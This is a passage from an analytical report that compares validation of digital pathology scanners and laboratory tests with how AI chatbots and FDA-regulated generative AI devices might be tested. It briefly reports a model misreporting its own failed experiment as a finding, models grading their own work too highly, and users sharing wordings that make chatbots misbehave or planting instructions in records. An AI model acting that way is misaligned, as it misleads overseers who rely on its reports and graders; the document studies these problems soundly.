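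The Roche paper concludes that such consistent results cast doubt on the need for large trials of every new scanner, and suggests that usability tests and evidence of image quality might be enough. Roche would save money if the FDA agreed, but the suggestion is reasonable. However, it depends on pass marks for bench tests, which the FDA has had no sound way to choose.

### Why the trials say little about single organs

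The overall rates conceal large differences between organs. These are the major discordance rates for prostate cases and for the four groups in which the Philips scanner did worst relative to the microscope, with Roche's results for the same groups:

| Organ group | Philips, screen | Philips, microscope | Roche, screen | Roche, microscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 12.0% | 11.3% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
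| Endocrine | 6.5% | 4.7% | 8.7% | 7.9% |
| Kidney tumors | 2.5% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Bladder | 7.3% | 6.1% | 14.1% | 12.2% |
| Gynecologic | 6.3% | 5.2% | 10.4% | 10.4% |

In its decision on the Philips scanner, which Innolitics reproduces, the FDA cautions that the study was not powered to analyze results by organ, meaning that it had too few cases of each kind to give a reliable answer. Among the endocrine cases, for example, only the screen diagnosis was discordant in nine pairs of readings, and only the microscope diagnosis in two. Six of the nine were thyroid cancers missed on the screen, four of them by the same pathologist. A split as uneven as nine to two would occur by chance about once in 15 times in a single group, and it is more likely still in the worst of 20 groups, which endocrine was.

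Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also checked for a consistent fault by looking for cases that all four pathologists misread on the screen but not with a microscope. A scanner that hid some feature of thyroid cancer, for example, should produce such cases. They found none among the 1,992 cases. In three cases, all gynecologic, three of the four pathologists had a major discordance only on the screen. This is good evidence against a fault that makes every reader miss something, but weaker evidence against one that makes a mistake somewhat more likely, because the resulting errors would be scattered among readers, as chance errors are.

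The Roche results also suggest that much of the pattern was due to chance. Pathologists did better with the screen than with the microscope on kidney tumors, and equally well on gynecologic cases. They did worse with the screen on bladder cases in both trials, so those cases may deserve further study.

### How many readings one use needs

A formula shows why Philips could not test every organ properly and what a similar trial of a general-purpose model would involve. Suppose both methods have the same true rate of serious errors, *p*, and each gets *n* independent readings. The standard error of the difference between their observed error rates, which is its typical random variation, is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

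A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors above the observed difference. Random variation might also push the observed difference itself upward, and leaving room for another 1.28 standard errors gives the product a 90 percent chance of passing if it really is as good as the old method. The margin, δ, therefore has to equal 3.24 standard errors, which gives:

*n* ≈ 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 1.28)² / δ²

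With *p* at 4.7 percent and a margin of 4 points, *n* is about 590 readings for each method. Cutting the margin to 1 point requires sixteen times as many, about 9,400.

The formula leaves out two features of the real trials. First, four pathologists who read the same difficult case tend to make the same mistake, so their readings are not independent. If they always agreed, the trial would need four times as many readings. Second, each pathologist read every case both ways, which removes much of the variation between cases. With as many split pairs as Philips had, and no clustering, about 230 pairs would be enough for the 4-point margin. The two effects seem to have roughly canceled out in the Philips trial, since treating every reading as independent gives an interval from −0.30 to 1.02, almost the same as the published one.

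Each separate use needs its own readings if the examiner wants a separate answer for it:

| Margin | One use | 20 uses | 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 590 | 11,800 | 590,000 |
| 1 point | 9,400 | 188,000 | 9.4 million |

These figures are for one method, so comparing two methods takes twice as many readings. The column for 20 uses corresponds to the 20 organ groups, and the 11,800 readings listed there are already more than the 7,964 screen readings in the Philips trial. Harder uses need more readings. With the microscope's discordance rate of 11.3 percent for prostate cases, the formula gives about 1,300 readings per method, and the Philips trial had 1,196.

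A developer can run an AI model 590,000 times fairly cheaply, but using the old method that many times is expensive. At 78 seconds each, 590,000 microscope readings would take about 12,800 hours. If a task takes a person a full day, testing a single use requires 590 days of skilled work, not counting grading. And even if the model were exactly as good as people at all 1,000 uses, about 100 of the tests would fail by chance.

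An examiner could save effort by pooling the uses, as Philips did with its organs. Pooling suits a scanner better than a language model, because a scanner's readers bring the same skill to every organ, while a model's results can change with the wording of a task. Pooling can also hide frequent failures in a rare use. If a model fails half the time at something that makes up 1 percent of its requests, its overall failure rate rises by only about half a percentage point, well within either margin. An examiner could pool ordinary uses and test the dangerous ones separately, but someone would have to decide in advance which uses are dangerous.

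### Failures too rare to appear in a trial

Comparing rates doesn't help much with failures so severe that even one in 10,000 would be too many. The usual tool for these is the rule of three. If a test produces no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. This bound comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*, the failure rate that would leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. For small *p*, the solution is very close to 3/*n*.

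The Philips trial had no case that all four pathologists got wrong only on the screen. By the rule of three, such cases could still make up to 3 in 1,992, or about one in 660. A laboratory that checks its own scanner on 60 cases and finds no failures has shown only that the failure rate is probably below 5 percent.

Suppose a chatbot developer wants to show that fewer than one conversation in a million gives someone usable instructions for a deadly poison. The developer would need three million conversations without such an answer, and a reliable way to judge all of them. If the chatbot had ten million conversations a day, the result would still be compatible with ten failures a day.

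Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that future conversations will resemble the ones in the test. Some users look for wording that makes a chatbot misbehave and share it once they find it, a problem that pathologists don't face with tissue samples. A failure that never appeared in three million ordinary conversations could therefore become common within a day.

### Employees as the old method

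The scanner trials relied on an old method to compare against, a defined population of cases and an agreed definition of a serious error. None of these exists ready-made for a general-purpose model, but for many tasks a skilled person can serve as the comparison, as the microscope did in the scanner trials.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried this with its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, using the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the test covered 11 tasks and six models. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

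Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised the models' work on every task if a person had submitted it, so that score does not mean the models were two-thirds of the way to replacing anyone. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

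Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch's index of benchmark results with roughly equal scores, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. An examiner who relied on the index would have missed that difference.

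Epoch's comparison differs from the Philips trial in that it holds models to a standard that employees are supposed to meet, whereas Philips measured how often pathologists with microscopes actually fell short. If Epoch's employees sometimes miss an item too, requiring 100 percent is a stricter test than any scanner has faced. The result also depends on which person the model is compared with. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, but not of an employee, at analyzing a data center. The microscope was an obvious comparator for scanners because pathologists would otherwise have used it. The alternative to a chatbot might be an expert, a hurried colleague, a web search or no help at all, and a model could easily be worse than the expert but better than the rest.

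Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping it makes sense for tracking progress, but it lowers the models' average. Philips kept its gallbladder and appendix cases in the total, although none had a major discordance.

### Which tasks and which errors to count

Eleven tasks from one research group do not represent everything people do with AI, and there is no agreement on what a representative sample should contain. Some general benchmarks choose their fields by share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in areas where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and they deliberately left out government and real estate. This selection suits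 investors who want to follow the leading models, but it would be a poor basis for a certificate because people in the omitted fields, such as staff in a city's housing office, can use the model too.

Sample size is a problem even within a chosen field. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* test models on long tasks in banking, law and consulting. On its leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5 percent, give or take 4.7 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5 percent, give or take 4.9. If those are 95 percent intervals and the scores are independent, Opus could be almost 9 points worse than Sonnet or almost 5 points better. By the scanner trials' rule, Opus would fail to show non-inferiority to Sonnet at a 4-point margin. Comparing the two models task by task would probably narrow the range, as it did when pathologists read the same cases twice.

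Agreeing on what counts as a serious error may be harder still. Major discordance works as a measure because pathologists broadly know which diagnoses lead to which treatments, but Roche's teams of adjudicators still differed by a factor of three. Lawyers could probably agree that a wrong payment date in a contract is a serious error. They would find it harder to decide whether a clumsy but valid clause is one, and harder again to set a single threshold for contracts, computer programs and advice to someone in distress.

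Using AI models as graders would make large trials affordable, but Epoch found that models rated their own work above better work by people. A grader with this bias could pass a model that blinded human adjudicators would have failed.

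## Validation by the laboratory that uses the device

### Why a cleared scanner needs another test

Philips ran its clinical trial at four sites, but every hospital that buys the scanner prepares tissue in its own way. A hospital's stain may be paler than the trial's, its network may be slower, and its patients may have different diseases. The College of American Pathologists therefore advises every laboratory to run its own validation before its pathologists diagnose patients from a screen.

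The College first advised laboratories to do their own validation in 2013, four years before the FDA authorized any scanner for primary diagnosis. Pantanowitz, Sinard and colleagues (2013), in *Validating Whole Slide Imaging for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology*, graded the evidence for each of their 12 statements. The statement that all laboratories should do their own validation rested only on the panel's expert opinion. A second panel kept it in an update that appeared online in 2021. That update, *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2022), calls it a good practice statement, meaning advice that seems clearly right but has little direct evidence behind it.

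### Sixty cases, read twice

Under the guideline, a laboratory picks at least 60 cases for each application, such as routine stained sections or frozen sections, and these should reflect the range and difficulty of its normal work. If pathologists will also read antibody stains or other special stains on screen, the laboratory adds another 20 cases. It tests the system as a whole, without validating the monitor or the network separately, and checks that all the tissue on each slide appears in the image.

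The same pathologist diagnoses each case once on glass and once on the screen. Two pathologists often disagree even when both use a microscope, so comparing one person's two diagnoses shows the screen's effect more clearly. As in the Philips trial, agreement doesn't show that either diagnosis is right.

At least two weeks should pass between the readings so that the pathologist has time to forget the case, but two weeks may not be long enough. Evans and colleagues cite an experiment in which three pathologists correctly recognized 40 percent of the slides they had seen two weeks earlier, and 31 percent after four weeks. The panel kept the two-week minimum because longer gaps made no visible difference in published studies, where average agreement was 93.2 percent with gaps of two to eight weeks and 93.3 percent with longer ones. None of those studies reported results for a gap under two weeks.

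The argument for 60 cases is weaker. The panel grouped published studies by size and found average agreement of 85 percent in those with about 40 cases, and 93 percent in groups averaging 64, 231 and 767 cases. It concluded that going beyond 60 neither improves nor worsens agreement. But the number of cases affects how precisely a study measures a pathologist's agreement with himself or herself, not how often the pathologist agrees. The group with about 40 cases also had just two studies, and they covered difficult diagnoses: precancerous changes in the upper digestive tract, and a skin lymphoma that can look like eczema. That difficulty alone could explain the low agreement.

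The panel's practical argument is better. Pathologists need to see enough cases to trust the system, and a laboratory has limited time. Some commenters on the draft thought 60 cases were too few to cover the variety of real practice, and others thought 60 were too many to be practical.

### What 57 out of 60 shows

If agreement falls below 95 percent, the laboratory should look for the cause and try to fix it. The figure comes from 33 published studies, in which the weighted average agreement was 95.2 percent and the median was 95.0 percent. Some commenters objected that 5 percent disagreement is too much if it affects treatment. The panel replied that 95 percent is "not intended to be a pass/fail mark" and that a lower result is merely below average.

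With 60 cases, 95 percent means 57 agreements. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 86 to 98 percent. The laboratory's true rate of disagreement could therefore be anywhere from one case in 50 to one in seven. These are the chances of getting at least 57 agreements for various true rates, assuming that the cases are independent:

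| True agreement | Chance of 57 or more out of 60 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 85% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 95% | 65% |
| 97% | 89% |

Validation will almost certainly detect a serious scanner fault, such as a misaligned lens that causes disagreement in a fifth of cases. But a laboratory whose true agreement rate is 90 percent still has about a one in seven chance of reaching the 95 percent mark, and a laboratory whose true rate is exactly 95 percent has about a one in three chance of missing it.

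The check also can't establish that the screen is as good as the microscope. By the sample-size formula for clinical trials, 60 readings per method are only enough to test whether the screen is worse by more than about 12.5 percentage points, three times the margin in the Philips trial. The guideline's basic design also doesn't include a second microscope reading of the same slide, so the laboratory can't tell how many of its three disagreements would have occurred between two microscope readings.

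The laboratory can learn more by examining the three cases. Evans and colleagues suggest asking whether the disagreements involve one kind of specimen, one or two pathologists, or a correctable fault in staining or scanning. If a problem remains, pathologists can keep reading that kind of case on glass slides.

Laboratories sometimes treat the 95 percent as a pass mark regardless. A Canadian network for second opinions on children's cancers had 14 pathologists at nine hospitals compare screen and glass diagnoses. The diagnoses agreed in 257 of 269 comparisons, or 95.5 percent. *Validation of A Nationwide Digital Pediatric Pathology Consultation Network* concludes that the network was validated because this rate exceeded the College's figure. Two more disagreements would have put the rate below 95 percent, although the network would have been practically the same.

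### Verifying the maker's figures or establishing new ones

The College's guideline is voluntary, but laboratories must obey CLIA. Under 42 CFR 493.1253, a laboratory that uses an FDA-cleared or approved test unchanged only has to verify the manufacturer's performance figures, but one that modifies a test or develops its own must establish the figures itself.

According to CMS's *Verification of Performance Specifications*, a laboratory must do the verification itself, although the manufacturer may supply a procedure and suitable samples. A laboratory with several identical instruments must verify each one. Several employees should take part, unless the instrument is fully automated, because results can depend on who runs the test. CMS sets no minimum number of samples, so the laboratory's director and technical staff decide how many to use.

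The laboratory must keep checking the device after it starts testing patients. Under the general rule in the eCFR, for most numerical tests, the laboratory must run two control materials with different concentrations on each day of patient testing. It must also recheck the instrument's calibration at least once every six months.

Laboratories can easily fall under the rule's stricter requirements. Antibody stains, for instance, behave differently depending on how a laboratory has preserved the tissue, and a new batch may need a different dilution. Genzen and colleagues think the FDA has probably significantly underestimated how much adjusting laboratories must do to get good results from stains it has cleared.

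### Proficiency testing

A laboratory that designs and grades its own evaluation may be too lenient, so CLIA adds an outside check, called proficiency testing, for many laboratory tests. A government-approved program sends the laboratory samples without revealing what they contain, then grades the results the laboratory reports. This usually happens three times a year, according to CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions about CLIA Requirements for Proficiency Testing*.

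Each round typically has five samples, and in most specialties a laboratory must get at least four right. A laboratory that gets 30 percent of samples wrong still has about a 53 percent chance of passing a single round, but only about a 15 percent chance of passing three in a row.

Laboratory staff know which samples come from the proficiency testing program, though they don't know the answers. They could give these samples to their best technician and run each one five times. CLIA therefore requires them to treat the samples like patients' specimens. According to the Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, this means running them the same number of times as patients' specimens and at the same time. Laboratories also may not share a proficiency sample with another laboratory.

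At least twice a year, a laboratory must check the accuracy of each test that proficiency testing programs don't have to cover. It can do this by splitting a patient's specimen with another laboratory and comparing the results, as CMS's *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024) suggests.

Proficiency testing scores have gradually improved under CLIA, most of all in laboratories that did not have to take part before 1988, according to *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*, an article in the laboratory trade magazine MLO. There are probably many reasons, according to the article, and some of the improvement may come from practice at taking the tests. But weak laboratories improved the most, as one would expect if the program worked.

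### When pathologists went home

Before 2020, CLIA required pathologists to sign their reports in a certified laboratory, which the pandemic made dangerous. On March 26, 2020, CMS announced in *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) Laboratory Guidance During COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* that it would let pathologists read slides at home without a separate certificate if their main laboratory had a certificate covering the work. CMS also said it would not penalize laboratories if a proficiency testing program canceled a round, though it suggested that they assess themselves in the meantime.

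The FDA relaxed its rules on equipment a month later. The FDA's *Enforcement Policy for Remote Digital Pathology Devices* (2020) allowed companies to adapt cleared scanners, viewing software and displays for use at home, or sell new ones without FDA clearance, as long as the products created no undue risk. The agency also suspended the special controls for these products, including the clinical study. In 2019 Philips had needed an FDA review to use another supplier's display panel, but in 2020 a pathologist could diagnose cancer on a laptop.

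The FDA relied on the people using the equipment instead of the manufacturer's evidence, which made local validation more important just when laboratories had the least time for it. The agency recommended that laboratories "consider performing a validation study where they deem necessary" and that pathologists judge for themselves whether an image was good enough. *Low-contact and high-interconnectivity pathology (LC&HI Path)* (2020) reports that Britain's Royal College of Pathologists told pathologists they could report some or many cases digitally without the usual one to two months of validation, but would still need to validate once normal services returned.

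Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York validated its system anyway, as Hanna, Reuter and colleagues (2020) describe in *Validation of a digital pathology system including remote review*. At home, 12 pathologists each read the complete caseload for one or more randomly chosen working days, using ordinary computers with screens from 13.3 to 42 inches. They then returned to the hospital and read the same slides with a microscope. The study covered 108 cases, with 254 specimens and 1,196 slides.

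Overall agreement was 98.8 percent, and the three disagreements were minor and would not have affected a patient's care. In one of them, a pathologist found one extra speck of thyroid cancer on the screen and two on the glass. When the pathologists looked at the images again, they could see the missed findings in all three cases.

The result probably overstates the agreement between the two readings. The average gap between readings was two days, because patients were waiting for their diagnoses. CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts* notes this as the study's only departure from the College's guideline, but it is a large one. If pathologists recognize 40 percent of slides after two weeks, they presumably recognize more after two days. Trainees had also drafted a report on each case before the first reading, which may have made the two diagnoses more alike. Three of the 12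 pathologists read more than half of the specimens and one read only two, so the study provides little evidence about some of the specialties. Even without these problems, finding no serious disagreements in 108 cases is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3 percent.

The study was more convincing as a search for local faults. Technicians had to rescan 39 of the 2,119 slides, 21 of them because the scanner had failed to read the barcode. The problem mostly affected slides from other hospitals, which carried the original hospital's label as well as Memorial Sloan Kettering's. The failures became less common after the vendor changed the software to read only the local barcodes. A trial in which each site scanned only its own slides would not have found the problem.

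Memorial Sloan Kettering had combined the scanner with its own viewing software, so it submitted the system to New York State as a laboratory-developed test. The state provisionally approved it, including for use at home during the emergency, according to *Integrated digital pathology at scale*.

Most of the relaxed rules for laboratories ended with the COVID-19 emergency on May 11, 2023, but CMS still allows pathologists to read digital slides remotely. The College of American Pathologists' *CMS Allows Pathologists and Lab Personnel Ability to Review Digital Slides Remotely* lists the conditions. The director of the main laboratory is responsible for work done at home, and violations there count against that laboratory's certificate. A pathologist who wants to read glass slides at home still needs a separate certificate.

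### Who would test a chatbot where it is used

The model's developer has probably never tested the hospital chatbot that explains laboratory results. The software firm has written instructions for the model and connected it to a database, and the hospital may have added its own policies, phone numbers and access to medical records. Any of these additions can change the chatbot's answers.

Under a rule like CLIA's, the hospital and the firm would have to establish performance themselves because they have modified the model. Even if they hadn't, they would have little to verify, because a developer's score on a reasoning benchmark doesn't measure how well the model explains a potassium result to a worried patient.

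Much of what CLIA requires a laboratory to check has a plausible counterpart for a chatbot. Accuracy would mean that the explanation is right, and precision that the same question gets the same advice when it is asked on another day or worded differently. An interfering substance might correspond to a line in a patient's record that the model mistakes for an instruction. The counterpart to checking that the normal values suit the laboratory's patients would be checking that the chatbot works for people who write in Spanish or misspell the names of their drugs.

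Many hospitals have not checked even simpler AI on their own data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey about predictive models, such as programs that estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate. Among hospitals that used these models, 61 percent had checked their accuracy on local data and 44 percent had checked them for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a "check" could be anything from a formal study to a cursory review.

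Local tests can find large problems. In a 2021 study, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis prediction program on their own hospital's patients. It missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospital stays. That program is a much simpler kind of software than a language model, but when Epoch AI tested general-purpose models on its own staff's work, it also found a difference that its benchmark index had not shown.

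The work involved in validation depends mainly on the task. At the pace of the Philips trial, a pathologist could read 60 cases on both glass and screen in under three hours, though organizing a formal validation takes much longer. A nurse could check 60 of the chatbot's explanations in a working day, at eight minutes each. But a law firm that compares a model with its own lawyers on 60 day-long tasks has to pay for 60 days of legal work before anyone starts grading. The firm would then know roughly as much as a laboratory with 57 agreements out of 60, and its results would cover only one use.

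### Shared testing and small users

Institutions can reduce the cost of validation by sharing it. Laboratories already do this through proficiency programs, in which one organization prepares the samples, keeps the answers secret and grades everybody the same way. A similar service for AI could send questions to a hospital's chatbot through the same page that patients use. The hospital couldn't give the tests special treatment, as a laboratory can with samples from the program, because it wouldn't know which conversations were tests.

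Pooling results would also reveal problems too rare for one hospital to notice. If 100 hospitals each tested 60 conversations, a failure that occurs once in 500 would turn up about 12 times in total, but most hospitals would never see it. The FDA shared results in a similar way during the pandemic. If an organization showed that a new component, such as the liquid for transporting a swab, worked as well as the original, and agreed to share its data, the FDA could publish the finding so that other laboratories could rely on it instead of repeating the study.

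Shared validation works less well when differences between users matter. Two hospitals can give the same model conflicting instructions, whereas a tube of transport liquid is the same everywhere. Pooling results can also hide poor performance at one hospital. The Canadian network averaged about 30 comparisons per hospital, so one hospital could have had eight of the 12 disagreements, and a much lower agreement rate than the others, without changing the overall result. A shared service would have to test each hospital's own chatbot and report the results separately.

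A more serious objection is that small users can't manage even a reduced amount of testing. A rural clinic may have nobody who can write test questions or investigate a bad result. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to test locally, so a strict requirement could leave poorer hospitals without AI tools or lead them to use the tools quietly.

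A small laboratory with a CLIA certificate of waiver is exempt from verification, but it may run only simple tests and must follow the manufacturer's instructions. The equivalent for AI would be to let a small clinic use a narrow product without testing it, as long as the clinic doesn't change the product. The manufacturer would have to establish how well the product works, and could spread the cost over all its customers. This would suit a chatbot that only explains laboratory results, but not a general-purpose model that clinic staff use for whatever they need, because nobody can say in advance which tests the manufacturer should run.

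## Testing generative AI the way clinicians are tested

Medical licensing has a similar problem. Nobody can list every patient a new doctor will see, so doctors take exams that sample the work, train under supervision and then treat whoever comes in. On August 18, 2026, in the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked the public whether it should test medical devices that contain generative AI in roughly the same way.

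The paper has no legal force. The FDA says it is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it doesn't propose a policy change or tell companies what evidence to submit. The agency also leaves open whether it could use these methods under its existing legal powers. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) writes that the proposals for testing before sale appear to fit existing FDA processes, but those for monitoring after sale may need new authority.

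The proposals apply only to medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that they don't help a developer work out whether its software is a device, so the status of general chatbots remains uncertain.

### The risk grid

The FDA would place each function of a device on a two-axis grid, based on what the function does and how bad the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) redraws the grid with the agency's own examples.

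The activity axis has four levels. The lowest is information that doesn't direct action, such as a heart disease risk score. The second is information that does, such as a warning to seek emergency care. At the third level, the software acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts on its own.

A function can be low on one axis and high on the other. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the hospital ranks high, even though the software only gives information. Advising a diabetic how to adjust a daily insulin dose also ranks high. Among fully autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, because that drug can be fatal if the stroke is caused by bleeding instead of a clot.

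The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so a company couldn't move its product down the grid by adding "talk to your doctor". A function for patients might rank higher than the same function for clinicians, because patients usually can't check the answer. Reviewers would look at whole conversations, since a chat that starts with general information can drift into instructions. They would count both too little and too much caution as mistakes, so a device that sent everyone to the emergency room would do badly.

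Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. When software acts more independently, people have less chance to catch a mistake, so the mistake is more likely to cause harm. On the grid, a clinician's supervision lowers the risk, as the pathologist's did for slide scanners, but it is one of several factors.

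It is still unclear how a position on the grid would affect a company. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each region would require, or how the regions relate to Classes I, II and III. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports having two axes but wants the FDA to use them only to plan evidence and manage risk, not to create new classes. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, also complains that the line between directive and non-directive information is hard to find. If a small difference in wording led to a much heavier burden, companies would design their products around the line instead of the risk. The criticism is fair, and the worked examples the Chamber asks for would help.

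The Chamber also objects to treating patient-facing functions as riskier merely because the user is a patient. It contrasts software that gives a patient something to discuss at a future appointment with software that recommends changing a medicine immediately. These are clearly different, but only if the patient waits for the appointment before acting.

The grid applies to functions, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes, but a general-purpose model has no fixed set of them. The same chatbot could suggest a cream for poison ivy in one conversation and help to treat a stroke in the next. An examiner who had to give it a single position on the grid would probably have to choose the one for its most dangerous likely use.

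### Ten elements to benchmark

The first stage of testing is what the FDA calls device benchmarking. A company would run the finished device through large numbers of reusable test cases, without involving patients. The agency suggests ten elements, listed here from Innolitics' account in simpler words:

| Group | Element | What the tests look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies | Sending a worsening patient for care in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm |
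| Safety | Staying in scope | Resisting tricks, emotional pressure and gradual drift, without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | Avoiding false confidence where experts disagree or information is out of date |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Asking follow-up questions and not settling on a diagnosis too early |
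| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses based on weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear and considerate language that doesn't coerce users or encourage blind trust |
| Generalizability | Robustness | Similar results over repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
| Generalizability | Subgroups | Similar results across populations, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
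| Agentic | Acting safely | Planning within limits, noticing failed tools and stopping for human approval before irreversible steps |

A company would use only the elements that suit its device's intended use and risk. A product like UpDoc's insulin software would need strict tests of its calculations and of whether it stays in scope, but might need few tests of diagnosis. The agentic element is for software that plans and carries out several steps itself, such as looking up a record and then ordering a test.

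Several elements address failures that researchers have already found. A test of scope would include emotional pressure like that from Weissman and colleagues' "desperate intern." Their experiment also shows why the FDA wants to penalize refusals. A chatbot that ignores a person describing anaphylaxis because emergencies are outside its purpose stays in scope but fails the patient. Telling the person to call an ambulance would help them while keeping the chatbot in scope.

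The FDA would expect companies to set their pass marks before testing and to base their grading rules on clinical guidelines or on rules that experts have validated. It would also expect graders, including any language models, to be independent of both the device company and the model's developer. This is sensible, since Epoch found that models rate their own work more highly. But independence may not be enough, because two models from different companies may have learned the same mistake from the same websites.

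The FDA is also considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare companies' products directly. The agency recognizes that a public benchmark's answers may have been in the model's training data, its questions may have become too easy, and its cases may not represent real patients. In the FDA's record of its 2024 advisory meeting on generative AI, an agency scientist, Dr. Badano, warned that benchmarks risk overfitting, meaning that a model does well on the test's data but not on other data. Whoever runs a shared benchmark would probably have to keep its questions secret and replace them regularly, as laboratory proficiency programs do with their samples.

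Lenz argues that the FDA hasn't explained how a company should write design requirements for software whose answers vary and may keep changing. In Lenz's view, a pass mark should come from those requirements, so explaining them arguably should have come before any discussion of risk grids or test methods. The objection seems right to me. The FDA could set an error limit for A1c tests because a standardized method gives the right answer for each blood sample. It has no comparable figure for how many follow-up questions a good triage device should ask.

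### Five ways to confirm the results

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs with real users, so the second stage is clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five approaches, each more rigorous than the last and generally riskier for patients. A device that advises people with chest pain whether to go to the hospital can illustrate them.

In a retrospective evaluation, the company gives the device information from past patients and compares its advice with what those patients turned out to need. The company may add synthetic cases where real ones are scarce. This is cheap and safe, but the device may ask for information that isn't in the records. If it asks whether the pain spreads to the left arm, and nobody asked the patient at the time, the test can't continue realistically.

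In a shadow deployment, the device receives information from current patients, but the company hides the device's advice from everyone involved in their care. The cases are up to date and mistakes harm nobody, but the test can't show whether people would understand or follow the advice.

Trained actors can supply what the records lack, because an actor playing a heart attack patient from a script can answer whatever the device asks. Medical schools already use such "standardized patients" to examine students. Alternatively, clinicians can review the device's work on real cases, with or without knowing which advice came from the device. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) argues that human experts notice subtle cues and context that automated measures have difficulty capturing. Badano warned that expert review is expensive and subjective.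 Roche's teams of adjudicators, for example, disagreed about what counted as a major error.

The most demanding approach is a prospective study, in which patients or clinicians use the device and researchers follow what happens. Some would assign people to the device at random. The FDA says it might not require a prospective study for every device, and the grid would help determine which devices need one.

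An experiment with the public suggests how much the first stage can miss. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. On their own, three language models from 2024 named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent, no better than a control group. Current models are better and may ask more useful questions, but a benchmark that gives the model a complete description of the case can't measure that improvement.

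Open-ended advice often has no single correct answer, so a study needs some other standard. The FDA suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a median clinician. A device could match the median clinician and still make many mistakes that a panel would avoid. As a standard, the median clinician is closer to the microscope in the Philips trial, and the panel is closer to what Epoch required of its employees. Digital Health Insights also points out that human clinicians don't face a strict three-strikes rule.

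The FDA acknowledges that such studies may be too small to answer the traditional questions about effectiveness, and asks how companies should set sample sizes. A company that wanted separate answers for chest pain, headaches and rashes could need hundreds of cases for each, according to the formula for the scanner trials.

### The finished product and the model inside it

A company would have to test the device as it intends to sell it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". The same model can behave very differently with different instructions, databases and filters, and hospitals use only the whole product with patients. Testing the product also lets the FDA start, as it usually does, from a stated intended use.

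But the company that sells the product may know little about the model. It probably rents access from a large developer that doesn't reveal what the training data contained or how the model failed in internal tests. The FDA has suggested that developers could voluntarily submit a confidential file about the model directly to the agency. A device company could then, with the developer's permission, refer to the file in its own application without reading it.

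In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to the FDA's drug reviews. A company that makes gel capsules might not want its customers to know the ingredients, but the FDA needs to know them to assess a drug that comes in the capsule.

According to Innolitics, the FDA would like the file to describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care, its benchmark results for different groups of people, and its safeguards. The developer would also say whether audit logs are available and commit to giving notice of updates.

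Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting such a file would not authorize the model for any use, and that each device company would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. The file would mainly avoid duplicated work, since fifty companies building on one model could all refer to the same description of it.

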